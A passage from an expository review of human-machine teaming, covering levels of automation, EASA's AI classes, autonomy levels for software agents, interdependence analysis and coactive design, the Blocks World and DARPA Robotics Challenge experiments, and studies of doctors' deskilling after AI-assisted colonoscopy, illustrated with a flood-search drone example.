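| Consent | 5 | The drone selected it, and the person confirmed or changed it | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 7 | The drone filed it, and the person could change it later | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

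Participants identified more targets and had less workload and stress under consent and veto than under manual and advice. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on these measures. But participants under veto left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest targets that the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues conclude that consent was best for this kind of mission.

The name "veto" is misleading, because those drones acted first and the person could only correct them afterwards. That is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The experiment did not test level 6, in which the person has a limited time to stop the action.

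The level numbers are also a poor guide to how much was automated and how much workload changed. Even in the "manual" condition the drones found and photographed most of the targets, so information acquisition, one of the four functions, was highly automated throughout. Workload barely changed between levels 1 and 4 but fell by almost seven points between levels 4 and 5, although the drone offered the same judgement at both and the main difference was that at level 5 the menu already had the drone's label selected.

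Five minutes is too short to show whether people stop checking after hours of mostly correct labels. There were too few route errors to rank the conditions. Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions, but the researchers had excluded six people with unusual scores for trust or distrust, which makes that finding harder to interpret.

### New scales for aircraft and AI agents

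The drones in that experiment could label a soldier but not plan a mission. Work from 2025 and 2026 deals with machines that can do much more. It has mostly introduced new scales and rules rather than tested the old levels in larger experiments. The aviation classes are the most detailed, because EASA ties each one to the authority the person keeps.

| EASA class | What the AI does | Authority of the person |
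|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps to acquire or analyse information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded | Decides and acts, with the person able to override it for safety after an alert | Limited |
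| 3B, non-supervised | Decides and acts with nobody overseeing it | None |

EASA uses "human-AI teaming" only for classes 2A (cooperation) and 2B (collaboration). In cooperation, the AI helps a person achieve the person's own goal, under a division of tasks set in advance. In collaboration, the person and the AI share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and can redivide the work in real time. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that discusses changes of plan with the pilot in ordinary language. This is close to horizontal cooperation, although the pilot remains accountable and can intervene in every action.

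The flood drones might not qualify as a team under this scheme, because they resemble EASA's example of class 3A, in which an operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. An operator who could intervene in every decision of all four drones would belong in class 2, but few people could keep that up. An applicant in doubt must choose the higher class, and a system that falls into several classes takes the highest. The class therefore stays the same even when the drones spend most of the day only making suggestions.

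The 2024 guidance stopped at class 2B. A June 2026 draft from EASA, open for comment until August 12, extends it to level 3, including operations in which the person is remote or absent. Binding rules are following separately. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act, as part of a rulemaking task. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* bases that task on the 2024 guidance. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, suitable alerts and a workable way to override the machine and recover.

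*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) names five levels of autonomy for software agents after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator directs every action, while the observer can only watch the logs and press an emergency off switch. "Operator" has a narrower meaning here than in human factors research.

At the approver level, the agent asks for help only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission for a consequential action. Feng and colleagues place the coding agent Devin at this level, and ask how designers can keep users from losing interest and approving everything. For the observer level, they ask what should happen after someone switches the agent off. For example, a coding agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished.

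Other researchers have begun to use such scales to set limits. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to sort a company's agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI that writes, defends and attacks software, adapts the deciding and acting stages of the 2000 model. It sets a maximum level for each kind of action in each phase of a project, so one agent might repair test code freely but need approval for every change to a live system. This avoids assigning a single level to the whole agent but requires more rules.

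### The dispute over levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military on science, wanted to drop levels of automation altogether. The co-chairs' memo in its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) said the task force had reviewed many military studies of levels and found them of little help in design. The studies focused on the computer instead of its collaboration with the operator, and implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission. The board proposed that designers state which mental functions the human and the computer would each perform, at each phase of the mission and for people at each rank, and make the trade-offs visible.

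Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a proper order. A program that filters options has great power over a person who cannot see what it left out, even though fetching options seems a lesser job than choosing among them. The flood detector has this power, since the operator never learns about the child at the window whom it failed to flag. They also show that a machine in the middle of the scale can be fully self-sufficient, because it does all the taskwork, yet have no self-directedness, because a person starts and approves everything. Their alternative, interdependence analysis, sets out what each party needs from the other at every step.

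Supporters of levels concede part of this. Onnasch and colleagues accepted that two systems cannot be ranked by how automated they are if one does more of an early function and the other does some of a later one. None of the 18 experiments in their 2014 meta-analysis made such a comparison, so the results do not help a designer choose between a drone that analyses everything but only makes suggestions and one that analyses little but acts on what it finds. Wickens, who co-wrote both the 2000 model and the meta-analysis, argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would address some of Kaber's doubts about the usefulness of levels in design.

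The stronger defence of levels is that they are useful to people other than designers. Baker and Phillips propose levels for spacecraft mainly to explain autonomy to lawmakers, officials and the public. They found similar scales, often running from 0 to 5, for drones, factories, surgery and telecommunications. But their comparison also gives critics some support, because all the scales they reviewed are based on the assumption that the machine will gradually replace the person, except perhaps as an overseer.

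A regulator can use the flood drones' automation class to decide how much evidence to require before they fly, because the class establishes whether the operator can intervene in every decision or only after an alert. For each task, the designer still has to work out what the alert should show, how long the operator has to respond, and what information the drone needs in return. These details may be quite different for two drones in the same class.

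## Interdependence between human and machine

Two parties are interdependent when each relies on the other, either because it must or because doing so improves the result. Function allocation tends to leave this relation out. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) cites a remark by March, Simon and Guetzkow that assigning tasks, if taken literally, eliminates problems of coordination. Those problems remain in real work, and coactive design is an approach to building machines that starts from them.

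### Dependence, mutual dependence and interdependence

One party depends on another when it needs an ability, resource or permission that it lacks and the other has. A drone surveying a flood depends on the operator's eyesight if its detector is poor, and on the operator's authority if it is not allowed to declare a building empty. Dependence is mutual when each party needs something the other has. For example, the operator cannot see the roofs without the drone, and the drone needs the operator to tell it which building is the care home.

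Johnson and colleagues define dependence a little differently, as lacking the capacity to perform an activity competently in a given context. Capacity includes knowledge, skills, abilities, and resources such as energy and time. Their definition does not mention anyone else, so a drone with four minutes of battery is dependent if its flight takes five minutes, even if nobody can help it, and independent if the flight takes two. They treat permission as part of the relationship between the parties.

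Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage required or opportunistic dependencies in joint activity. A required, or "hard", relationship makes up for something a party lacks. An opportunistic, or "soft", relationship lets parties do better together although each could manage alone. For example, the relationship is required when the operator confirms a sighting that the drone has no permission to confirm. It is opportunistic when the operator hears that a helicopter is approaching and warns a drone that would probably have avoided it anyway. Johnson and colleagues consider mutual dependence too narrow a definition of interdependence because it covers only required relationships.

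Their word "complementary" also matters, because two parties can need each other for a job even when one of them can operate alone. A cargo car needs a railway engine to move. The engine can move without the car, but needs it if the job is to move cargo. Likewise, a flood drone can fly without an operator and needs one only because the job is to get people off roofs.

Relationships that solve one dependency often create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find a safe path must now tell the dog where to go. If the flood agency lets a drone choose its own streets, the operator no longer has to plan its route but has to find out which streets it has finished. The drone also needs to be told when a boat crew has already cleared one of its streets.

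### Four types of task interdependence

Interdependence can also be classified by how the members' work fits together. In 1967, the organisation theorist James Thompson described three types: pooled, sequential and reciprocal. The scheme Hughes and Habli applied adds an intensive type.

| Type | How the work fits together | Example from the flood search |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Members contribute separately, without interacting | Each drone searches its own district, and the agency adds up the results |
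| Sequential | One member must act before another can | The detector flags a shape, and then the operator accepts or rejects it |
| Reciprocal | Two members go back and forth | The operator asks for a lower pass, sees the new picture and asks for a view from the other side |
| Intensive | All members work together as a unit | Two drones watch a flooded street from both ends while the operator guides a boat through it |

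These types can be required or opportunistic. For example, a sequential relationship is required when a boat crew cannot set out until someone gives it a location, and opportunistic when a drone can start its search without waiting for the operator's advice on where to begin.

Of the 54 studies they coded, 22 involved sequential interdependence, 18 intensive and 14 reciprocal. None involved pooled interdependence, because the team members always interacted to some extent. Their scheme gives each team one label, but a real drone team may need several. The four flood drones can have pooled interdependence with each other for most of the day while each has sequential interdependence with the operator. The drones' work stops being pooled when the operator falls behind, because a sighting from one district delays the operator's response to a sighting from another.

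### Cooperation as managing interference

In 2001, the French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc proposed that two agents cooperate when each pursues goals that can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and each tries to manage the interference to make the other's work, or a common task, easier. Interference can be helpful or harmful. The operator needs the drone's picture to make a decision, which is interference in Hoc's sense. The operator's check on the detector's label is too, since it can change what the drone does next.

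Hoc's account is particularly useful for conflicts between agents that are each doing their job well. Suppose the operator wants a drone to stay over a roof until the boat arrives, while the drone's program is conserving battery for the streets it has yet to search. Neither lacks an ability, so a list of who can do what would not show the problem. They cooperate if the drone reports how many streets a longer wait would leave unsearched and the operator takes that into account.

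Under Hoc's definition, agents can cooperate without a common goal. A television helicopter and a flood drone that adjust their paths to avoid each other are cooperating, although no one would call them a team. The definition therefore covers more than human-autonomy teaming and is not enough by itself to determine whether a machine is a teammate.

### Observability, predictability and directability

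Christoffersen and Woods had already asked designers to make machines observable and directable. Johnson and colleagues add predictability, and apply all three requirements to the human as well as the machine.

Observability means that a party shares the relevant parts of its status and of its knowledge about the team, task and surroundings, and that the others can notice and interpret those signals. Displays that explain a machine's reasoning can help provide this. Predictability means acting consistently enough that others can rely on those actions when they plan their own. Directability is the ability to influence what others do, through anything from a direct order to a suggestion or a timely warning.

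Machines also need to observe, predict and direct humans, though this is easier to overlook than the human's need to do the same with machines. If the drones get no signal that the operator is talking to a boat crew, all four may send alerts in the same minute. If a drone has no estimate of how long the operator will take to answer, it cannot decide whether to wait or to search the next street and come back. If it has no way to direct the operator's attention, it can only put its most urgent sighting at the end of the queue.

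In Terrence Fong's 2001 work on remotely driven robots, a robot could ask a person "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, it decided for itself. In Fong's model, help went only one way, with the human making up for the robot's weaknesses. Johnson and colleagues extend the model so that the machine can also help the human perceive, plan or act.

Johnson and colleagues' standard is sufficiency, which means that a designer provides enough of the three properties to support the chosen relationships, without having to maximise any of them. Too much information can be as harmful as too little. For example, an operator with four drones has no use for the temperature of every motor. Johnson and colleagues use a table to choose which relationships to support.

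### Interdependence analysis of a possible survivor

Interdependence analysis begins like an ordinary task analysis, by dividing a job into subtasks and listing the capacities each requires. The designer then rates how well each party could perform each subtask, and how much the other could help. Johnson and colleagues use four colours for the ratings, but each colour means something different for performers than for supporters, so the table below uses words.

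The task is to confirm a possible survivor after the detector has flagged a shape on a roof. The ratings are illustrative and assume that the operator can see the drone's video. Without it, the operator's rating for recognising anybody would be "none", so a designer has to revise the table as the system develops.

| Subtask | Required capacity | Drone performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Drone supports |
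|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a close view | Steady flight near roofs and wires | Unreliable | More reliable | Partial | Required |
| Recognise a person | Telling people from heaps of clothes | Unreliable | More reliable | Unreliable | More reliable |
| Judge the danger | Knowledge of the building and its residents | None | No route | Reliable | Faster |
| Fix the position | Accurate coordinates | Reliable | No help | Unreliable | More reliable |
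| Confirm the sighting | The agency's permission | None | No route | Reliable | No help |

"Partial" means the performer has some of the capacity but not enough to do the subtask alone. An operator steering by hand over a delayed radio link cannot correct for a gust in time, so the drone has to keep itself level. "No route" means the drone could not perform the subtask even with help.

Each row lists the alternative ways of doing one subtask. There are three ways to get a close view: the drone flies in alone, it flies in while the operator points out wires, or the operator steers while the drone keeps itself level. There are four ways to recognise a person, two to judge the danger, three to determine the position and one to confirm the sighting. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 72 ways of doing the whole job.

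The table helps a designer choose which of the 72 routes to build. Only the operator can confirm a sighting, so every route ends with the operator, and the whole search can stall if that person is busy or the link fails. The agency could give a second person permission to confirm sightings. Both the operator and the drone can handle recognition, but neither does so reliably, so it makes sense to keep both routes open. The drone can determine the position alone, so building a tool for the operator to do it would probably waste time.

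The designer next works out what each chosen relationship requires. For the operator to help the drone recognise people, the interface has to provide roughly the following.

| Property | What the operator needs | What the drone needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The flagged picture, with the shape outlined and the time it was taken | A signal that the operator has opened the picture or is busy |
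| Predictability | A fixed rule, such as waiting 60 seconds and then saving the position and moving on | An estimate of how long an answer will take |
| Directability | A way to ask for another angle or overrule the detector | A way to interrupt when the battery allows only one more pass |

An engineer can build and test each entry, which is the main advantage over telling the engineer to make the drone a good teammate. There are usually several ways to meet a requirement. Fong's robot showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question on a handheld screen, and Johnson and colleagues judge that this was enough.

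The final step is to check whether a new mechanism has damaged another relationship. Suppose an engineer saves radio capacity by having each drone discard shapes that its detector gives a low score. The operator can no longer help with those shapes, so the support rating for them in the second row falls from "more reliable" to "no help", even though the change may have looked like a minor adjustment to the radio.

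The ratings are the weak point of the method. They come from the designer's judgement, and a designer who overrates the detector will see no need for the operator's help. A rating can also change during a single flight, for example when glare from a low sun makes the detector much worse. The table lists what the parties could do for each other but does not show how much of the operator's time each form of help would take.

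### The value of a second route

Suppose a drone flying by itself gets a usable close view of 90 roofs out of 100, and an operator steering by hand would succeed at 80 out of 100. If the operator tries whenever the drone fails, and the two kinds of failure are independent, the chance of success is:

1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.98

The drone succeeds at 90 of 100 roofs, and the operator then succeeds at eight of the remaining ten. The failure rate falls from 10% to 2%, even though the operator is less reliable than the drone.

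But both routes use the same drone and camera in the same air. If strong wind causes most of the drone's failures, it will spoil the operator's attempts as well. If the operator succeeds at only three of the ten roofs where the drone failed, the combined rate is 93%. Someone also has to notice the failure. If half of the drone's bad pictures go into the file as usable, the operator tries only five of the ten roofs, and the combined rate is 94% even if the failures are independent. With both problems together, it is 91.5%, barely better than the drone alone. So a second route helps most when it fails for different reasons and when the interface makes failures easy to see.

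### The Blocks World for Teams experiments

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2012) reports an experiment that raised an agent's autonomy without adding support for joint work. The researchers expected greater autonomy to reduce the burden of managing the agent but also to make the agent more opaque, or harder for its partner to follow and anticipate. At some point, they expected, the opacity would outweigh the reduced burden.

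The experiment used Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which players collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Each of 24 students at Delft University of Technology played with a software agent. The two could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room. The agent never made mistakes in its assigned tasks, and it remembered everything it had seen. But it reported only that it had finished a task, never what it had found or was about to do.

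Everyone played under four conditions.

| Condition | What the person told the agent to do | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Go to a room, enter it, pick up a block | Nothing |
| Combined steps | Go to and enter a room, deliver a block | Nothing |
| Subtasks | Find or deliver a particular colour | Which room to search |
| Whole goal | Achieve the goal | Which room to search, which colour to fetch, and when to deliver |

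The burden on participants fell steadily as commands went from single steps to the whole goal, both in their rankings and in the number of commands they gave. Opacity rose just as clearly. The agent also spent less time idle. The average completion time was shortest in the subtasks condition, as predicted, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, whereas a typical error, such as both players fetching the same colour, might add 30 seconds.

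Johnson and colleagues note that the whole-goal condition was not the fastest for 83% of participants. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with four conditions, any one of them would not be the fastest for 75% of participants by chance alone.

The evidence on coordination is better. The agent blocked its partner from entering a room far more often in the whole-goal condition than in any other, and both players carried the same colour almost only in that condition. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five in the whole-goal condition and three in the single-steps condition, which is too few to prove much. Most participants (63%) thought the team performed best in the subtasks condition, while 17% chose the whole-goal condition. Participants also significantly preferred the subtasks agent. One explained that it was "automatic, but still have control".

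In the experiment, the most independent agent was not the best partner when it shared almost no information. Better support might have fixed the problem, but no condition combined full autonomy with that support. A fifth condition could have tested this with an agent that pursued the whole goal but announced each colour before fetching it. These announcements might have prevented most of the duplicated work. The whole-goal agent was also the only one that could choose a colour itself, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of greater autonomy from those of automating that choice.

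*RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a second experiment that looked at opportunistic help. Twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60% of their communication consisted of progress updates and reports of where the blocks were, none of which they needed to finish. When the required order of blocks became more complex, progress updates became the most common kind of message, while reports about the rooms and the assignment of tasks became less important.

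These results suggest which messages a software teammate might need to send. But the researchers inferred the messages' importance from their frequency, and people also say plenty of things that don't help. A better test would compare teams that could exchange such messages with teams that could not.

### Coactive design in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The best-known use of coactive design was in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which DARPA held in 2013 as the first phase of a competition to develop robots for disaster response. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had to walk over mud, hills and debris, attach a hose to a spigot and turn a valve, and drive a vehicle along a road with obstacles. There were five versions of each task, with up to 30 minutes for each attempt.

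DARPA imposed a delay of at least half a second on the link and rewarded teams for sending less data, to encourage autonomous solutions. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson and Bradshaw worked, accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. It won with 52 points out of 60, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34.

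Johnson and colleagues describe how the analysis shaped the pickup stage of the hose task. Because the link was delayed, the operator could do almost nothing to help the robot balance, so the team put much of its effort into reliable walking. Recognising the hose was easy for a person, so the team never wrote a program to do it. The operator dragged a virtual hose onto the real one on the screen to give the robot the hose's position. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the error was observable because the virtual hose slid off the real one, and the operator could correct it by dragging the virtual hose back.

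The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back as a script. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not verify its own grasp and the operator had no chance to check it. Playing the script one step at a time let the operator anticipate a problem, but the operator could then only abort and write a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

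The team used 50 scripts across the five hose runs, and half of them ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused the scripts nine times per run to check them and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time by other means. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen, but three of the five runs would have failed without the option to control individual joints.

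These numbers are good evidence that second routes helped this team complete the hose task, but weaker evidence that coactive design won the contest. No comparison team had the same engineers and walking software but a different design method. The account also comes from members of the winning team, who acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without the method. In the 2015 finals, which used physical robots, IHMC came second to a South Korean team from KAIST.

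It is also unclear how well the approach would work with several machines. An operator with one robot can manage nine pauses in a 30-minute run. If four flood drones each paused as often, the operator would have to handle a pause about every 50 seconds, on top of the corrections and the calls to boat crews. Designers of such teams have to limit the operator's help, even where the table shows it would improve reliability.

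### Lawless's physics of interdependence

Lawless (2022), in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, proposes a much more ambitious theory. He argues that nobody can understand an interdependent team by adding up its members, and that researchers should describe the team with concepts from physics. The main one is entropy, a measure of disorder. When members fit together well, the structure of the whole team produces less entropy than the members would separately. Less of the team's available energy then goes into holding it together, which leaves more for the work. He expresses the trade-off as:

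Δ(structure) × Δ(performance) ≈ C

Here Δ is the uncertainty in the entropy that the team's structure or performance produces, and C is a constant. Lawless concludes that the best teams have no unnecessary members, and that people can find good members only by trial and error.

The equation is not yet usable for a drone team, because Lawless gives no value for C and no procedure for measuring the entropy of an operator and four drones. The reasoning also has a gap. The equation relates two uncertainties, but Lawless uses it to predict how *well* a team performs, and a team whose performance is highly uncertain may be erratic rather than good.

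Lawless's main case is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier movements each time. It identified a hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, waited one second to avoid reacting to a false alarm, and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. A phone had distracted the operator. Lawless attributes the crash to a lack of interdependence between car and operator.

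That diagnosis is partly reasonable, but it can be made without the concept of entropy. The operator got no warning during the five seconds when the car's software had trouble classifying the pedestrian, and the car did not respond to the operator's inattention. Those are failures of observability and directability in both directions. The US National Transportation Safety Board also identified problems beyond the interaction between operator and car, including Uber's poor safety culture and software that predicted no path for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

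Lawless also cites research in which interdependent teams of scientists were more productive, and his own findings that more competitive countries have higher living standards and that education is associated with innovation in the Middle East and North Africa. Some of these results may be sound, but they concern people and countries and don't test whether entropy predicts the performance of a human-machine team. He explains his business examples, such as the failed merger of AOL and Time Warner, after the fact.

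Lawless's most relevant practical claim for design is that redundant members make a team worse. The Uber crash doesn't fit this claim well, because the company had disconnected the Volvo's own safety systems, and Lawless himself reports that removing this backup increased the risk. He could reply that a useful backup is not redundant. But then a designer needs some way to distinguish useful backups from redundant members before an accident, and trial and error is a poor method for that.

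## The stages from dependence to interdependence

Designers have to decide how much a machine should be able to do alone before it works closely with people. One model in human-autonomy teaming compares a machine's development to growing up. The machine first depends on its operator, then becomes independent, and finally becomes interdependent with the operator. If this process goes wrong, the two become codependent, each relying on the other and unable to work acceptably when the other fails.

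### From a self-help book to machines

The stages come from *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective People*, a 1989 self-help book by Stephen Covey. As Abbass and colleagues summarise it, people start out dependent, for instance on their parents, and mature through independence to interdependence.

They applied the idea to machines in 2018, in one paragraph with a diagram. They had just quoted the Defense Science Board's advice to think of autonomous systems in terms of collaboration with people, and wanted an account of autonomy that included its social side. They added awareness of self to the two usual parts of autonomy, self-sufficiency and self-directedness. They called the model "perhaps a useful conceptualisation" and did not test it.

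Rauffet uses the model to describe how machines have developed. He holds that they have already left the dependent stage, in which a person is always present to control them and switch them between modes. They have reached independence, in which they sense their surroundings and adapt without anyone intervening. He considers this stage limited and temporary, and compares the machine to Icarus escaping his father's control. To improve further, in his view, the machine has to adapt to what others do and influence them in return.

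The flood drones could be at any of these stages.

| Stage | What the operator does | What the drone does | When the radio link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Steers the drone and judges every picture | Keeps itself level and sends video | The drone hovers or lands, and its search stops |
| Independence | Marks a district and collects the results afterwards | Chooses streets, runs the detector and lists its own sightings | The search continues almost unchanged |
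| Interdependence | Checks doubtful sightings, passes on news from the boats and changes priorities | Searches, asks for help with doubtful shapes and warns when its battery is low | The drone searches alone under stricter rules, and the operator works from the last map |
| Codependence | Waits for the drone's flags, and no longer keeps a map or searches unmarked video | Waits for an answer to each flag before choosing the next street | The drone stops, and the operator does not know which streets remain |

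The independent drone loses little when the link fails because it hardly uses the link. This is a weakness while the link works, because the drone may spend ten minutes on a street that a boat crew cleared an hour earlier, and nobody notices the people its detector misses.

Interdependence raises the problem of conflict, which the other stages mostly avoid. Abbass and colleagues define conflict as a case where one agent can get what it intends only if another does not, and they argue that an interdependent machine must be able to cope with it. For example, if two boat crews each want the same drone overhead, the drone has to recognise that it cannot satisfy both.

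### Independence as a fallback

According to Abbass and colleagues, an interdependent agent that loses communication can fall back on independence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the four drones together search 40 streets an hour with the operator's help, whether they are interdependent or codependent. Without that help, interdependent drones still search 30 streets an hour, while codependent drones search none.

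| Share of the time the link works | Independent drones | Codependent drones | Interdependent drones with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 streets an hour | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| 60% | 30 | 24 | 36 |

Codependent and interdependent drones perform equally well while the link works, so an agency that tests its drones only in good conditions cannot tell which kind it has. Codependent drones also outperform independent ones as long as the link works more than 75% of the time, which makes them tempting to build. But these averages don't reflect how the outages are spread. Losing the link for 20% of a ten-hour search is a nuisance if each outage lasts a few seconds, but people may die if the link is lost for two hours straight while the water is rising.

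The fallback can be less capable than normal operation. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes spacecraft that respond to an internal fault by staying operational while they request recovery instructions from Earth. Even at level 0 of Baker and Phillips's spacecraft scale, the craft switches itself into a safe mode when something goes wrong, although people on the ground command everything else. The equivalent for a flood drone is to fly home before its battery runs out. A better fallback would let it continue searching but still not allow it to declare a building empty.

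Other machines can also provide a fallback. Abbass and colleagues describe one approach in which every agent in a team has a broad range of skills, so that the others can take over from any agent that is lost. They also warn that identical agents share the same design faults. If a programming error makes a drone misjudge its battery when it flies alone, all four drones could come down in the same outage.

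### Two accounts of codependence

Abbass and colleagues place codependence on a separate, "maladjusted" path that leads straight from dependence. Codependent agents may function, but they lack resilience because harm to one directly affects the other. Rauffet instead describes codependence as a trap on the winding path to interdependence. People and machines caught in it cannot do without each other, and both risk losing their autonomy. He cites Gaspard Koenig's warning that intelligent assistants could make people lazy, until they can no longer challenge the machine or train it to solve new problems.

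These accounts suggest different causes. On the separate path, a party never learns to work alone, while in Rauffet's trap people lose an ability they once had. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper, uses medical terms for both problems, taken from Berzin and Topol. Never-skilling is the failure to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it, and deskilling is the erosion of an existing ability.

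An operator who has trained only with the detector's outlines may never have learned to find people in plain video. That operator needs training with the detector off. Someone who searched by eye for twenty years before the detector arrived may just need regular practice. Machines become codependent through redesign instead. For example, an engineer might remove the drone's route planner to save power because the operator has always answered in time.

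To tell codependence from interdependence, an agency can remove each party in turn and see what the other can still do.

| Drones without the operator | Operator without the drones | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acceptable | Interdependent, if they do better together than apart |
| Acceptable | Not acceptable | The operator depends on the drones |
| Not acceptable | Acceptable | The drones depend on the operator |
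| Not acceptable | Not acceptable | Codependent |

The result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. If the standard were finding new survivors, every operator would fail, because nobody on dry ground can see the roofs without a drone. A fairer standard is doing what the agency needs during an outage, such as sending boats to the sightings already on the map and answering calls from residents. The agency should choose the standard before the test, since afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever happened. It can also turn off only the detector and leave the video on, to test whether the operator can still recognise people.

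### What happens when doctors lose the AI

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

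*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres during roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then turned the AI on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors continued to do many examinations without it. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

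In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. With AI, the rate was 25.3%, below the original level but not significantly so.

The comparison had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. One possible cause is workload. Poland suspended a screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, also lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients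 as possible explanations.

The rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest. This could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 15 points among the five female doctors but by only 3 among the 14 male doctors, and the smaller fall could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so any extra misses were probably among the less dangerous growths.

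Even if the AI caused the decline in detection, the doctors had not necessarily lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on it may have left them less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. The detection rate alone cannot show whether a doctor has stopped looking carefully or has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully might recover as soon as someone points this out, but one who has forgotten needs retraining.

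Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial with a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

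| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced group's rate stayed somewhat higher than at the start, mostly because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start.

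The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not settle the question. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over three and a half years could have hidden a loss. The measure also excluded the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, which does not include a fall as large as the Polish estimate but does include smaller ones.

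Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. They found no decline in detection without AI over three years, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) objected that doctors had found significantly more invasive cancers in the group without AI, and suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. The cancers also averaged about two centimetres across, so he considered AI unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. This dispute concerns the effect of AI while it is on. On deskilling,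 Okumura concedes that the studies differ too much in length, participants and methods for a definitive conclusion.

Ordinary performance figures would not reveal a loss of this kind. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals that received AI. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until someone took the AI away.

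Whether the Polish doctors could still work acceptably without AI depends on the standard. Their average adenoma detection rate stayed above 20%, but it fell from above to below 25%, the threshold Okumura's group used to separate high detectors from low ones.

### Factories and cockpits

Rauffet illustrates the growth of interdependence with the histories of several industries. For factories, he uses a 2016 classification by Romero and colleagues.

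| Generation | How people work | What the machines are like |
|---|---|---|
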